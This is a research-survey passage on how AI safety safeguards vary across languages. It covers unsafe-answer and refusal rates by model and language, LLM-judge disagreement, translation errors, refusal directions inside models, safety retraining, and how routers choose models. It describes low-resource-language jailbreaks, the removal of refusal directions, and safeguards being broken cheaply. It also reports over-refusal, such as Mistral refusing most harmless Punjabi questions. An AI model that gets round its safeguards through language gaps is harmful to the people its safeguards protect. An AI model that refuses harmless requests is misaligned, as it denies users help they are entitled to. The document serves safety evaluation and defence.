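| Qwen1.5 7B | 49.5% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 4.0 |

The languages and prompts are the same in every row, so the differences come from the models. On the South Asian requests, GPT-4o mini gave about eight times as many unsafe answers as Claude Sonnet 4. These rates exclude English, so the table doesn't show whether the models do better in English.

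GPT-4o's instructions defined "unsafe" to include wrong or misleading answers, and a quarter of the prompts were harmless questions, so the unsafe column does not measure only harmful answers. Qwen1.5 7B is a small, old model, and its 49.5% probably reflects its poor command of these languages as much as its willingness to help with harm. Newer Qwen models, such as the one in Apple's Chinese products, may behave quite differently.

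Qwen also varied least between languages, because its safe rate was low in nearly all of them. An operator who looked only for equal treatment might therefore pick the worst model in the table. Refusal rates can mislead in a similar way. Mistral refused more often than any other model and still had the second-highest unsafe rate, so it can't have refused the right prompts very reliably.

Mistral refused 61.6% of the harmless control questions in Punjabi. The next highest rate for any combination of model and language was 33.6%, for Qwen in Hindi, and the tenth highest was 21.6%. No other model's Punjabi rate was among the ten highest, so replacing Mistral with any of the other nine models would have cut needless refusals in Punjabi by at least 40 percentage points.

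Pattnayak and Chowdhuri give most prominence to a different number: a prompt received the same label in all twelve languages only 12.8% of the time. This figure can be low even when most labels agree, because a single different label breaks the match. If each label had an 85% chance of matching the usual one, independently of the others, all twelve would match only about 14% of the time. The paper's separate consistency scores, which range from 58.0% to 84.8% per model, suggest less variation between languages.

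Grok has the lowest unsafe rate in this table and the highest harmful-answer rate in the study by Zhang and colleagues. These results contradict each other less than they seem to, because one study tested Grok-3 and the other tested faster versions of Grok 4. The requests also differed, with one set built around South Asian social tensions and the other around more general crimes and harms. A developer's name doesn't reliably predict how safe a model will be on a new set of requests.

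### A test with human graders

Government AI safety institutes and other public bodies ran a joint exercise that relied more on people. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, ranging from French and Japanese to Telugu and Swahili (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). An LLM judge graded the answers, then human annotators checked them, and the humans' verdict counted where the two disagreed.

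Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, with every language staying within roughly 10% to 15% of the English result for both models. The average share of acceptable answers was 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other, but the report doesn't specify which model got which score. In Swahili, the difference between the two models reached 31 percentage points in some categories of harm, so the choice of model could affect a Swahili speaker's safety more than writing in Swahili instead of English.

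English did not always score highest. On privacy, it was about 8 points below the best language for one model and about 14 points below for the other. The weakest category was jailbreaks, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. Japanese and Korean are not low-resource languages by most standards.

These results are modest evidence. The models date from 2024, most languages had few annotators, and the figures come from a single run. Annotators sometimes changed their judgments when they saw the same prompt again. But people who knew the language read the answers, which was not the case in most of the larger studies.

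### Refusing too much

A model can also fail users by being too cautious in their language. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) shows both too little caution and too much on the same requests. Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of unsafe prompts in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. Another model refused unsafe prompts about equally often in every language, but its rate of refusing safe prompts rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages.

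The second model would have looked stable in a test that contained only harmful requests, but it refused harmless questions two to four times as often in other languages as in English. An operator who replaced Llama with it to protect Turkish speakers would also cause them more needless refusals.

LinguaSafe, a 2025 benchmark in twelve languages, tests for this oversensitivity as well as for harmful answers. Its prompts are translated, culturally adapted or written directly in each language. According to Zhang and colleagues, only a fraction are written directly, and those have no matched versions in the other languages. They are more natural but harder to compare, since a difference between Hungarian and Malay could come from the questions.

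General rankings have also begun to count both failures. On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on how reliably they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

Some models refuse harmful requests at a very steady rate across languages. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, gave four models 190 harmful requests in nine combinations of English, Chinese and Spanish. Depending on the combination, GPT-5.4-mini refused 97.4% to 99.5% of the requests, and Mistral Small 4 refused 73.7% to 88.4%. All three languages have plenty of text, so this doesn't show that GPT-5.4-mini would be as steady in Swahili. On a small set of harmless prompts, changing which part was translated made no detectable difference to GPT-5.4-mini's results, but whether it over-refuses in other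 languages remains an open question.

### Graders that disagree

Almost all of these numbers depend on an LLM judge, and replacing the judge can change them a lot. In a pilot by Zhou and colleagues, one judge rated 6.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers unsafe, while another rated 17.4% of the same answers unsafe. The second judge seems to have required less detail to count an answer as useful to a wrongdoer.

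The two judges agreed much better about whether the model had refused. In the main experiment, people checked 185 answers, and the judges matched the human labels for 182 and 183 of them on refusal, and for 178 and 177 on unsafe help. These are good scores, but a refusal is easier to recognise than a dangerous answer, so a refusal rate is easier to trust.

Changing the judge affected the results less in the study by Zhang and colleagues. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-5.2 as the judge, the harmful-answer rate rose from 28.8% to 32.7% for one Grok configuration and from 6.6% to 9.7% for GPT-4o mini. Grok's rate was still far higher than GPT-4o mini's, so a large difference between models can persist when the judge changes, but a three-point gap between languages might not.

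A judge whose accuracy depends on the language is a bigger problem for comparing languages. In the joint exercise, the judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. These differences are about as large as the safety gaps the exercise was meant to measure. The disagreements most often arose when an answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content, because the judge tended to accept the warning.

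Refusals also differ between languages. Vij and colleagues report that answers in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct refusal, which would seem impolite. A judge looking for the equivalent of "I can't help with that" could miss a polite refusal, or mistake a polite answer for a refusal.

Other checks found similar unevenness. For the South Asian languages, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri measured agreement between GPT-4o and human annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi. Sabadin and colleagues cite research in 28 languages in which models used as evaluators struggled with harm that depends on context, such as subtle bias. A person who knows the local insults may notice harm that these models miss.

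Sometimes the judge gives no verdict. Zhou and colleagues used a model to check whether translated requests had kept their original intent, and it returned an empty reply for 117 of 2,205 harmful items. Only 3 of 17 chemical and biological requests passed this stage and reached the final analysis, partly because of missing verdicts. The test therefore provides very little evidence about some of the most dangerous requests.

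### Translations that change the question

A translated request may no longer be harmful. In an audit, *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found that translation preserved the meaning and intent of harmful requests in 96.6% of cases in Haitian Creole, 91.2% in Swahili, 88.5% in Lao and 74.0% in Igbo. About a quarter of the Igbo requests therefore differed in meaning or intent from the English versions, so a ten-point safety gap between Igbo and English would be hard to interpret.

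A high automatic quality score doesn't guarantee that a translated prompt is still harmful, because one wrong word can make a request harmless while leaving the sentence fluent. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) translated harmful prompts into five Indian languages and scored the results with COMET-Kiwi, a program that rates the accuracy and fluency of translations without a human reference. The average was 0.866 out of 1, with little difference between languages. The paper relied on native speakers to check whether the requests were still harmful.

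Even a human-translated test set has such errors. Native speakers working with Zhang and colleagues rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They found 40 poor or unintelligible and noticed problems in another 66. One Bengali prompt used the word for medicine instead of the word for illegal drugs. Models answered what looked like a question about pharmacy, which may have lowered their safety scores.

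These mistakes explain some of the strangest results, but translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the prompt-by-language gaps. The researchers suggest that cultural differences may explain some of the rest, because 12 of 30 well-translated prompts they examined referred to American institutions or stereotypes that mean little elsewhere.

Poor comprehension can instead make a model look safer than it is. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), a case study of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, therefore measures both how often a model understood the prompt and how often it gave a harmful answer.

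### Comparing the two spreads

Four of the studies tested several models in several languages in enough detail for a rough comparison. The rows use different measures, so figures can be compared across a row but not down a column.

| Study | Difference between languages | Difference between models |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 9.7 points for Grok, between English and Bengali | 25.8 points between the safest and least safe configurations |
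| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | Standard deviation of 4 to 14 points within a model | Standard deviation of about 25 points |
| Vij and colleagues | Within about 10% to 15% of English | 11.4 points on average, up to 31 in Swahili |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2.1 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 14.7 for Mistral Small 4 | 11.1 points in English |

In the first two rows, the model clearly matters more than the language. In the joint exercise, the two matter about equally on average, but the model matters more in Swahili. Among the high-resource languages in the last row, which matters more depends on the model.

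The difference between models depends heavily on which models the researchers chose. Without the two old 7B models, the standard deviation across models in the South Asian study falls from about 25 points to about 15, which is not much more than the variation between languages within some models. A product that routes between two recent models from one developer might show a much smaller difference. For example, OpenAI's published scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna differed by less than a point on violent and nonviolent wrongdoing.

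Recent models also differ widely in safety. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how the research group FAR.AI tested four leading models' safeguards against helping with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, under identical conditions. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but the testers broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. The test did not compare languages, but if a router could choose among these four models, the level of protection would depend heavily on its choice.

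Language seems to matter less for the strongest models. GPT-5.4-mini hardly varied between languages, and GPT-5.6 Luna held up far better than Llama 3.1 8B in the African-language test by Azime and colleagues. But a good English score doesn't guarantee safety in other languages. Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of unsafe prompts in English, but its refusal rate was 28 points lower in Turkish.

An operator that moves Swahili speakers from a strong model to a weak one changes the average level of safety and also gives them a model that may be less safe in Swahili than in English. Adding an average language gap to an average model gap could badly underestimate the combined effect on these speakers.

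### Why the studies disagree

The choice of models explains a good part of the disagreement between studies. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested several models in 59 languages. Translation raised an Olmo model's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 13.7%, while a Llama model was most vulnerable in English. A study of only the Olmo model would have reported the opposite trend from a study of only the Llama model.

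Safety also varies with the requests, as the second test set in the study by Zhang and colleagues showed. It also depends on how the requests are put into each language. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, adapting prompts to the local culture, instead of just translating them, lowered the harmful-answer rate for most of the leading models but raised it for Apertus-8B. Neither version is obviously the right one, because the translated prompt resembles what an English-speaking attacker would send, while the adapted prompt is probably closer to what a local user would write.

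Studies also calculate their rates differently. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 60, gives harmful help with 20, and answers the other 20 harmlessly. Its harmful-answer rate is 20%. The study of Yoruba and Pidgin also reports a rate that excludes refusals, which would be 50% for this model. A bypass rate would give a third number, depending on what the model did in English. All of these measures are legitimate, but a reader who puts them in one chart will see disagreements that aren't there.

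Finally, what counts as harmful varies by place. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry group, notes that the same answer can be low-risk in one setting and dangerous in another because laws, institutions and infrastructure differ. The joint exercise had a mild example of this. Canada's annotators found that a Cantonese prompt meant to test copyright violations involved a T. S. Eliot poem that was already out of copyright in Canada. A model that helped with the request would have failed the test even though the help was legal there.

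## Why does safety training weaken outside English, and can more training repair it?

Suppose a model refuses to help the dog poisoner in English but helps in Swahili. It may have learned from too little Swahili text, or from enough text but with too little safety training in Swahili. With either shortage, the model might not recognise the Swahili request as harmful, or it might recognise the harm and answer anyway. "Recognise" here means only that the model's internal numbers differ between harmful and harmless requests.

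The repair depends on the cause. If a model can't distinguish the poisoner from the worried owner in Swahili, it probably needs to learn more Swahili. If it can distinguish them but still doesn't refuse the poisoner, a small adjustment might be enough.

### Too little text, or too little safety training?

Small open models tend to refuse less in languages with less text on the web. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, sent harmful requests in 23 languages to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The models refused 87.9% of the requests in languages above 1%, 78.9% in those between 0.1% and 1%, and 43.9% in those below 0.1%.

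The amount of text doesn't explain everything, though. Llama 3.1 8B refused 57.0% of the requests in Japanese, a top-group language, and 76.6% in Hebrew, a middle-group one. In Swahili, Gemma 2 9B refused 86.2% and Qwen2.5 7B refused 22.9%. Gemma may just have had more Swahili text to learn from, which is hard to check because developers rarely publish their training data. But a lack of text can't explain why 22 of the 61 configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested were less safe in English than in low-resource languages.

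Training a model on more text in a language can even make it less safe. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on entirely harmless text in a new low-resource language was enough to jailbreak a model. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reports that an AfriqueQwen model, from a family adapted to African languages, often complied with harmful requests in English.

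Safety training is harder to measure than text, but we can get a rough idea of how uneven it is from how much safety research covers each language. Yong and colleagues collected nearly 300 papers published from 2020 to 2024 at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, then discarded the 28% that were not about language-model safety. English appeared about ten times as often as Mandarin, the second most studied language. Since Mandarin has an enormous amount of text, a language can have plenty of text and still get little safety research.

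In 2024, 118 of the papers covered only English and 35 covered at least one other language. The gap was five papers in 2020, but the English-only share didn't grow. It was six of seven papers in 2020 and 77% in 2024. About half of the English-only papers didn't name the language they studied. Only one paper covered Afrikaans, as one of about 30 languages.

The review counts papers rather than training examples, and it covers one group of venues up to 2024. The available data is similarly skewed toward English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English. A shortage of safety training is therefore a plausible cause, but showing how much it matters would take a training experiment.

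### What happens inside the model

Aziz and colleagues tried to find out whether their three models recognised the harmful requests that they failed to refuse. As a model reads a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, did the same for harmless requests, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction that points from "harmless" to "harmful". Each request then gets a harmfulness score:

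$$s(x) = h(x) \cdot v, \qquad v = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

Here h(x) is the activations at the end of request x, and the two μ terms are the averages. The score measures how far the request lies along direction v.

An initial test showed that the direction is involved in refusal. Removing it from the activations cut refusals of harmful requests in the high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models.

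Next, they used the same direction to score requests in the other languages. They measured the result with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all of them, including several where the model seldom refused.

A model can separate the requests and still fail to refuse because the scores shift downward in low-resource languages. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 5. In English, the poisoner's request might score 8 and the owner's 2, while in Swahili they might score 4 and 1. The poisoner's request scores higher than the owner's in both languages, so the AUC is perfect, but the model refuses the poisoner only in English.

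If low scores are the problem, raising them should bring back refusals. The researchers added the direction to the activations, which restored refusals in many cases, though low-resource languages needed a larger push. They then built a repair that doesn't change the model's parameters. A simple classifier, adjusted with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language, decides whether to push a request toward refusal or away from it. Across six low-resource languages, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones rose from about 10% to 12.7%. These rates may be slightly too high, because the LLM judge tended to count some answers as refusals that human checkers did not.

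The paper's title calls these failures "action failures, not representation failures", meaning that the models represent the harm but don't act on it. The experiments support the paper's more careful conclusion that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures.

About a third of the harmful requests still got past the repair, and poor recognition may be one cause. The reasons varied by model. In Gemma, 93.7% of these failures happened because the classifier mistook a harmful request for a harmless one. In Qwen, 67.8% happened after the classifier had correctly labelled the request and the researchers had applied the push, so a low score can't fully explain those failures.

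The score may also reflect differences other than harm. The harmless requests came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, so they differed from the harmful ones in subject and wording too. A model could separate a request to poison a dog from a request for a recipe just by reacting to the word "poison". To show that it recognises harm, it would have to separate the request to poison a dog from a request for help by an owner whose dog has eaten rat poison.

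Balani and Panda (2026) ran this kind of test as a direct reply in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*. They trained a classifier on a model's activations for English requests and applied it in nine other languages. When the harmless requests were unrelated to the harmful ones, the AUC in Qwen2.5 7B was at least 0.977 in every language. When the harmless requests resembled harmful ones, the AUC was still 0.993 in French but fell to 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic, which is close to guessing. A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, gave similar results.

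This is a serious problem for the broad claim in the title, but it doesn't prove the claim wrong. Balani and Panda didn't measure refusals, so we can't tell whether the model would have answered the requests the classifier got wrong. Their description of the test set mixes up which half is harmful, probably because of a writing error. They also used compressed versions of the models, and their classifier was trained only on English. It could have failed in Amharic because the model represents harm differently in that language, rather than not at all.

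Ifebi and colleagues avoided that last difficulty by training a separate classifier for each of 18 languages. They also paired each harmful request with a harmless version of the same sentence, changing a letter "inciting violence" to one "encouraging peace", for example. This is a harder test than using unrelated instructions, although a classifier can still recognize the harmful version by its alarming words.

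| Study | Harmless requests | Where the score or classifier came from | AUC in low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | Unrelated everyday instructions | Ten high-resource languages | Above 0.85 in most |
| Ifebi and colleagues | The same sentence without the harmful phrase | Each language separately | At least 0.85 in the group with Swahili, near chance in Yoruba and Zulu |
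| Balani and Panda | Requests that resemble harmful ones | English | About 0.79 in Swahili and Telugu, 0.56 in Amharic |

Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the cause depends on the language. In their third group, which contains Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, the models often represented the harm without refusing. In Yoruba and Zulu, the harm signal had nearly disappeared by the late layers, so recognition itself had failed.

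Their other measurements make this division less clear. When they sorted the failures by type, most were "mixed", with both the harm signal and the refusal signal too weak. They found no case in which a strong harm signal reached the refusal mechanism and the model still failed to refuse. In the lowest-resource group of languages, the directions that represent harm were almost at right angles to the English ones, so a harmful request in those languages hardly registers along the English directions.

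*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* also found a weak refusal signal in four African languages. Harmful requests kept less than 10% of the English signal in nearly every combination of model and language. The main exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. A weak signal can still rank harmful requests above harmless ones, so this result is partly compatible with the high AUCs that Aziz and colleagues found. But for Qwen2.5 in Swahili, the signal was slightly negative, meaning harmful requests scored no higher on average than harmless ones. This conflicts with Aziz and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5, perhaps because the two studies used different test requests.

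These studies suggest that small models have a weak but usable harm signal in Swahili that often fails to trigger a refusal. In Amharic, Yoruba and Zulu, their recognition of harm looks poor once the test gets harder. All the models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so larger ones may work differently.

The disagreement also affects the repair. If a model's activations distinguish questions about poison from questions about recipes, but not a poisoner's question from an owner's, pushing the model toward refusal will make it refuse both the poisoner and the owner. Aziz and colleagues measured over-refusal with unrelated instructions, so their figure of 12.7% would not include these mistaken refusals.

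Balani and Panda also looked at one way a lack of text might weaken the signal. Before a model reads a request, software splits it into short pieces called tokens. The vocabulary of tokens usually comes from training text, so words in languages that are rare in that text tend to break into more tokens. Qwen needed 8.2 tokens in Telugu for each word of the English original, but only 1.1 in Mandarin. Languages that needed more tokens generally lost more accuracy on the hard test, but Hindi needed about as many as Amharic and lost far less. Nine languages are too few to separate the effect of needing more tokens from the effect of having less training text.

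### Smaller and compressed models

A router built to save money sends many requests to small models, and there is some direct evidence that small models lose more safety outside the major languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 in twelve European languages. The 8B model gave harmful answers to 2.0% of harmful requests in the six high-resource languages and to 18.5% in the other six. The 70B model's rates were 1.6% and 4.4%. In Slovenian, the rates were 33.7% for the 8B model and 7.4% for the 70B model.

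In English, the small model was safer than the large one, with a harmful-answer rate of 0.6% compared with 3.3%.

The Qwen2.5 models followed a similar pattern. Between the same two groups of languages, the rate rose from about 6% to 17% for the 7B model and from about 3% to 4% for the 14B model. A smaller model may have less capacity for languages that rarely appear in its training data, but these tests don't show whether that explains the difference.

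Model size isn't decisive either. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b stayed at or below 2% in all twelve languages, while the slightly larger Mistral Small 24B averaged 6.7% in the high-resource group and 11.0% in the other group. The OpenAI model almost always refused with the same English sentence, which protects people, but a Latvian speaker may not understand much of it.

Operators can also save money by compressing a model. The usual method, quantization, rounds each parameter to a less precise value. If harmful requests in Swahili already score close to the model's refusal threshold, small rounding errors could push more of them below it. This would follow from the downward shift that Aziz and colleagues observed, but none of these studies tests it.

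There is little direct evidence on compression. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024) tested models with 8 to 103 billion parameters in more than 20 languages. Scores on automatic tests fell more for languages with non-Latin scripts, and human evaluators noticed damage that the tests missed. The study measured ability rather than safety.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) compared five quantization methods and found that safety results changed less in English than in other languages. *Silent Alarm* (2026) describes earlier research in which compression weakened refusals in some cases but unintentionally strengthened them in others. An operator therefore can't tell how compression has affected a model's safety in Swahili without testing it.

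### Can more training close the gap?

Krasnodębska and colleagues tested whether more training can repair safety. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. These versions gave harmful answers to 59% and 68% of the test requests, respectively. The researchers then trained them on a new dataset, RefusEU, which pairs each harmful request with a refusal and a harmful answer. They used Direct Preference Optimization, which makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely.

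The high-resource languages were English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The lower-resource ones were Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. The researchers trained each model on four mixtures of these languages. The table shows averages for the lower-resource group. An LLM judge scored correctness from 1 to 5 on short, harmless tasks such as rephrasing a sentence.

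| Training mixture | Harmful answers, 8B | Harmful answers, 70B | Correctness, 8B | Correctness, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, refusal removed | 59.0% | 68.7% | 2.05 | 4.15 |
| Balanced, all twelve languages | 6.0% | 0.8% | 1.71 | 3.31 |
| Six high-resource languages | 3.9% | 5.2% | 1.59 | 3.55 |
| English only | 3.3% | 9.1% | 1.14 | 3.48 |
| All except English | 2.9% | 2.9% | 1.63 | 3.71 |
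| Original model, for comparison | 18.5% | 4.4% | 2.67 | 4.01 |

All four training mixtures greatly reduced harmful answers. In the high-resource languages, every trained version averaged below 3% harmful answers. Even English-only training carried over to the other languages, so a shortage of safety training in a language doesn't automatically leave its speakers unprotected.

For the 70B model, training on English alone was still clearly worse than training on the balanced mixture. It left harmful-answer rates of 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, while the balanced mixture brought both below 2%. The balanced mixture had twelve times as many examples, which may explain part of its advantage but can't explain all of it, because the mixture without English was nearly as large and did less well.

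In the paper's own figures, the 8B model gave harmful answers to 2.5% of requests after English-only training and 3.5% after balanced training, averaged over all twelve languages. This contradicts the statement in the paper's text that balanced training gave the lowest rates for both models.

After the English-only training, however, the 8B model answered in the language of the request only 47% of the time in the lower-resource languages, down from 84%. Some of its apparent safety in Slovak may therefore come from switching to English. The 70B model almost always kept to the user's language.

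The researchers trained the 8B model on one language at a time. After training only in Latvian, it gave harmful answers to 8.1% of requests in Latvian and 35.0% in English. After training only in English, its rate in Latvian was 6.2%. Training in English therefore reduced harmful answers to Latvian requests slightly more than training in Latvian did, even though both versions answered in Latvian about half the time.

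These results may make the repair look easier than it would be in practice. The training and test requests came from the same generation process and covered the same kinds of crime. Removing the refusal direction also probably left much of the models' earlier safety training in place, so the new examples may have reactivated that training. But on two outside tests, the 8B versions' average rates of toxic language fell from nearly 20% before training to below 5% after it.

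The safest version of the 70B model also lost the most correctness in the lower-resource languages, where its score fell from 4.15 to 3.31. In the high-resource languages, the same training lowered its score by only about 0.2 points. Scores on Global MMLU, a multilingual test of general knowledge, barely changed, so an operator who relied on that test would have missed the loss. The size of these drops is uncertain because some entries in the paper's correctness table repeat entries from its fluency table, probably through a copying error.

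The researchers didn't test for over-refusal. Every training example taught the model to refuse, so some of the lost correctness could come from refusing harmless requests, possibly including the one from the owner of the poisoned dog.

It is also unclear how far these results extend beyond Europe. Krasnodębska and colleagues class Polish as low-resource, while Aziz and colleagues class it as high-resource. Latvian has far less online text than English, but a model may have quite different difficulties with Latvian than with Amharic.

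Training on multilingual refusals can also make models less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained three small models to imitate the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini, using about 28,000 prompts in ten languages, and found that this reduced safety on a separate set of test prompts.

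## Does the router judge other languages as well as it judges English?

A learned router depends on its estimates of how well each model would answer. In the most detailed test of such estimates across languages, which used mathematics problems, estimates learned from English were less reliable in the nine other languages. A router that chooses by language only has to identify the language, which is easier, but it can still get it wrong, especially when a message is short or mixes languages.

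### How a prediction becomes a choice

The usual rule is to pick the model with the highest predicted success after subtracting a charge for its cost:

$$m^*(x) = \arg\max_m \big[\hat p_m(x) - \lambda c_m\big]$$

Here p̂ is the predicted probability that model m answers request x correctly, c is the model's cost, and λ sets how much cost matters. The router ignores cost when λ is 0 and favours cheaper models more strongly as λ increases.

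Suppose the owner of the poisoned dog asks how much rat poison is dangerous for a ten-kilo dog. Using invented numbers, say the cheap model costs 0.25, the strong one costs 1, and λ is 0.2. Multiplying the costs by λ gives charges of 0.05 and 0.20, so the router uses the strong model only if its predicted success is more than 0.15 higher than the cheap model's. Amazon's Bedrock router works in much the same way, switching models only above a set margin.

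| | Cheap model | Strong model | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, predicted and actual | 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80 | 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 | Cheap |
| Swahili, predicted | 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | Cheap |
| Swahili, actual | 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55 | Strong |

In English, the cheap model is the right choice. In Swahili, the router predicts that the cheap model has a 70% chance of answering correctly, but the actual chance is 30%, so the owner gets the cheap model instead of one with a 75% chance. The router's records would show the 70% prediction, and the operator would not notice the error without checking the Swahili answers.

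The mistake changes the choice because it is much larger for one model than for the other. If both predictions had been 0.20 too high, the strong model would still have been 0.45 ahead and the router would have picked it. So the predictions have to be comparable between models as well as between languages.

### Mathematics problems in ten languages

Paganelli and colleagues tested this rule on 3,000 competition mathematics problems, translated from English into nine languages with DeepL. They used eight configurations of open models with up to about 20 billion parameters. Two of these were the same model, gpt-oss-20b, at low and high reasoning effort. Each configuration answered every problem five times in every language, and its success rate was the share of correct answers. The table shows four configurations in five of the languages.

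| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | gpt-oss-20b, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.6% | 72.8% | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Chinese | 63.0% | 63.8% | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Turkish | 52.6% | 57.4% | 82.1% | 88.2% |
| Telugu | 32.2% | 43.5% | 58.0% | 84.9% |
| Swahili | 14.5% | 41.8% | 68.3% | 64.7% |
| Average of all ten languages | 52.5% | 59.5% | 81.4% | 85.9% |
| Estimated relative cost | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

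Qwen3-4B solved 71.6% of the problems in English and 14.5% in Swahili. Bad translations can't explain most of that drop, because gpt-oss-20b solved 64.7% of the same Swahili problems.

An operator who chose a model by its English results could again pick the wrong one. Qwen3-4B is a third cheaper than Qwen3-8B and almost as good in English, but in Swahili it solves about a third as many problems.

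The researchers predicted whether a model would succeed on a problem from the model's activations at the end of the problem, before it had written any of its answer. They trained one predictor on 2,100 English problems and another on 210 problems in each of the ten languages, also 2,100 in total. For comparison, they trained a separate predictor for each target language on 2,100 problems in that language.

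A predictor needs to rank problems well, giving higher scores to those the model will solve. It also needs to be calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match how often the model succeeds. In an example from the paper's appendix, a model solves easy problems 75% of the time and hard ones 25% of the time. A predictor that scores them at 100% and 0% ranks them as well as one that scores them at 75% and 25%, but each of its probabilities is off by 25 points. These errors matter because the routing rule subtracts costs from the probabilities and compares the results between models.

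The English-trained predictor for Qwen3-4B kept most of its ranking ability in the other nine languages. Its AUC for separating successful attempts from failed ones averaged 0.729, compared with 0.741 for the multilingual predictor and 0.758 for the predictors trained on the target languages.

The difference in calibration was much larger. The average gap between predicted and actual success was 0.125 for the English-trained predictor and 0.043 for the multilingual one. All eight configurations showed the same pattern, with average gaps of 0.095 and 0.038. After English-only training, the same predicted probability could correspond to a different success rate in each language.

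A router is pointless if it has to run every model on every request to choose one. Paganelli and colleagues therefore ran each problem through Qwen3-4B and used its activations to predict the success of all eight configurations. This also made ranking harder. For gpt-oss-20b at high effort, the English-trained predictor had an AUC of only 0.545 outside English, barely better than guessing, while the multilingual one reached 0.693. The reassuring result about ranking therefore applies mainly when a model's success is predicted from its own activations.

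| Router | Correct answers | Estimated cost saving |
|---|---|---|
| English-trained | 80.8% | 33.7% |
| English-trained, then recalibrated | 85.0% | 10.8% |
| Multilingual | 86.6% | 13.0% |
| None, always gpt-oss-20b at high effort | 85.9% | 0% |

The English-trained router did worse than always using the strongest model. All three routers in the table ran with λ at 0, so they ignored cost. The English-trained router saved 33.7% only because it often predicted that a cheaper model would do better, and it was wrong often enough to lose five points of accuracy.

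The multilingual router's lead over the strongest model is small. The 95% confidence interval for the router's score runs from 84.8% to 88.3%, which includes the strongest model's 85.9%. The saving is better established, with an interval of 10.2% to 15.9%.

Recalibration adjusts the scale of each model's predictions without changing how they rank the problems. It recovered most of the lost accuracy at this setting, but over the full range of λ it closed only about a quarter of the gap between the English-trained and multilingual routers on a combined measure of success and cost. Poor calibration therefore explains part of the English-trained router's failure, and poor ranking probably explains much of the rest.

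The paper gives the routers' results only as averages over the ten languages, so we can't tell which speakers lost the most. But we can use its success rates for each language to estimate how well a fixed rule would have done. If English, Chinese, Russian and Swahili problems had gone to Qwen3.5-9B and the other six languages to gpt-oss-20b at high effort, about 86.6% of the answers would have been correct, the same as with the multilingual router, at a roughly similar saving.

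This fixed rule has an advantage because it uses the test results to pick the models. Still, the multilingual router may have learned little more than which model is best in each language. If so, a language detector and a short list of those models could do nearly as well, at least for mathematics.

These results measure correctness, not safety. A router that predicts correct answers could count accurate instructions for the dog poisoner as a success. The loss of calibration between languages might be larger or smaller for a predictor trained to estimate the chance of a safe answer. Mathematics is also an unusual subject because its notation and numbers stay the same in translation. The costs are estimates rather than bills from a working product.

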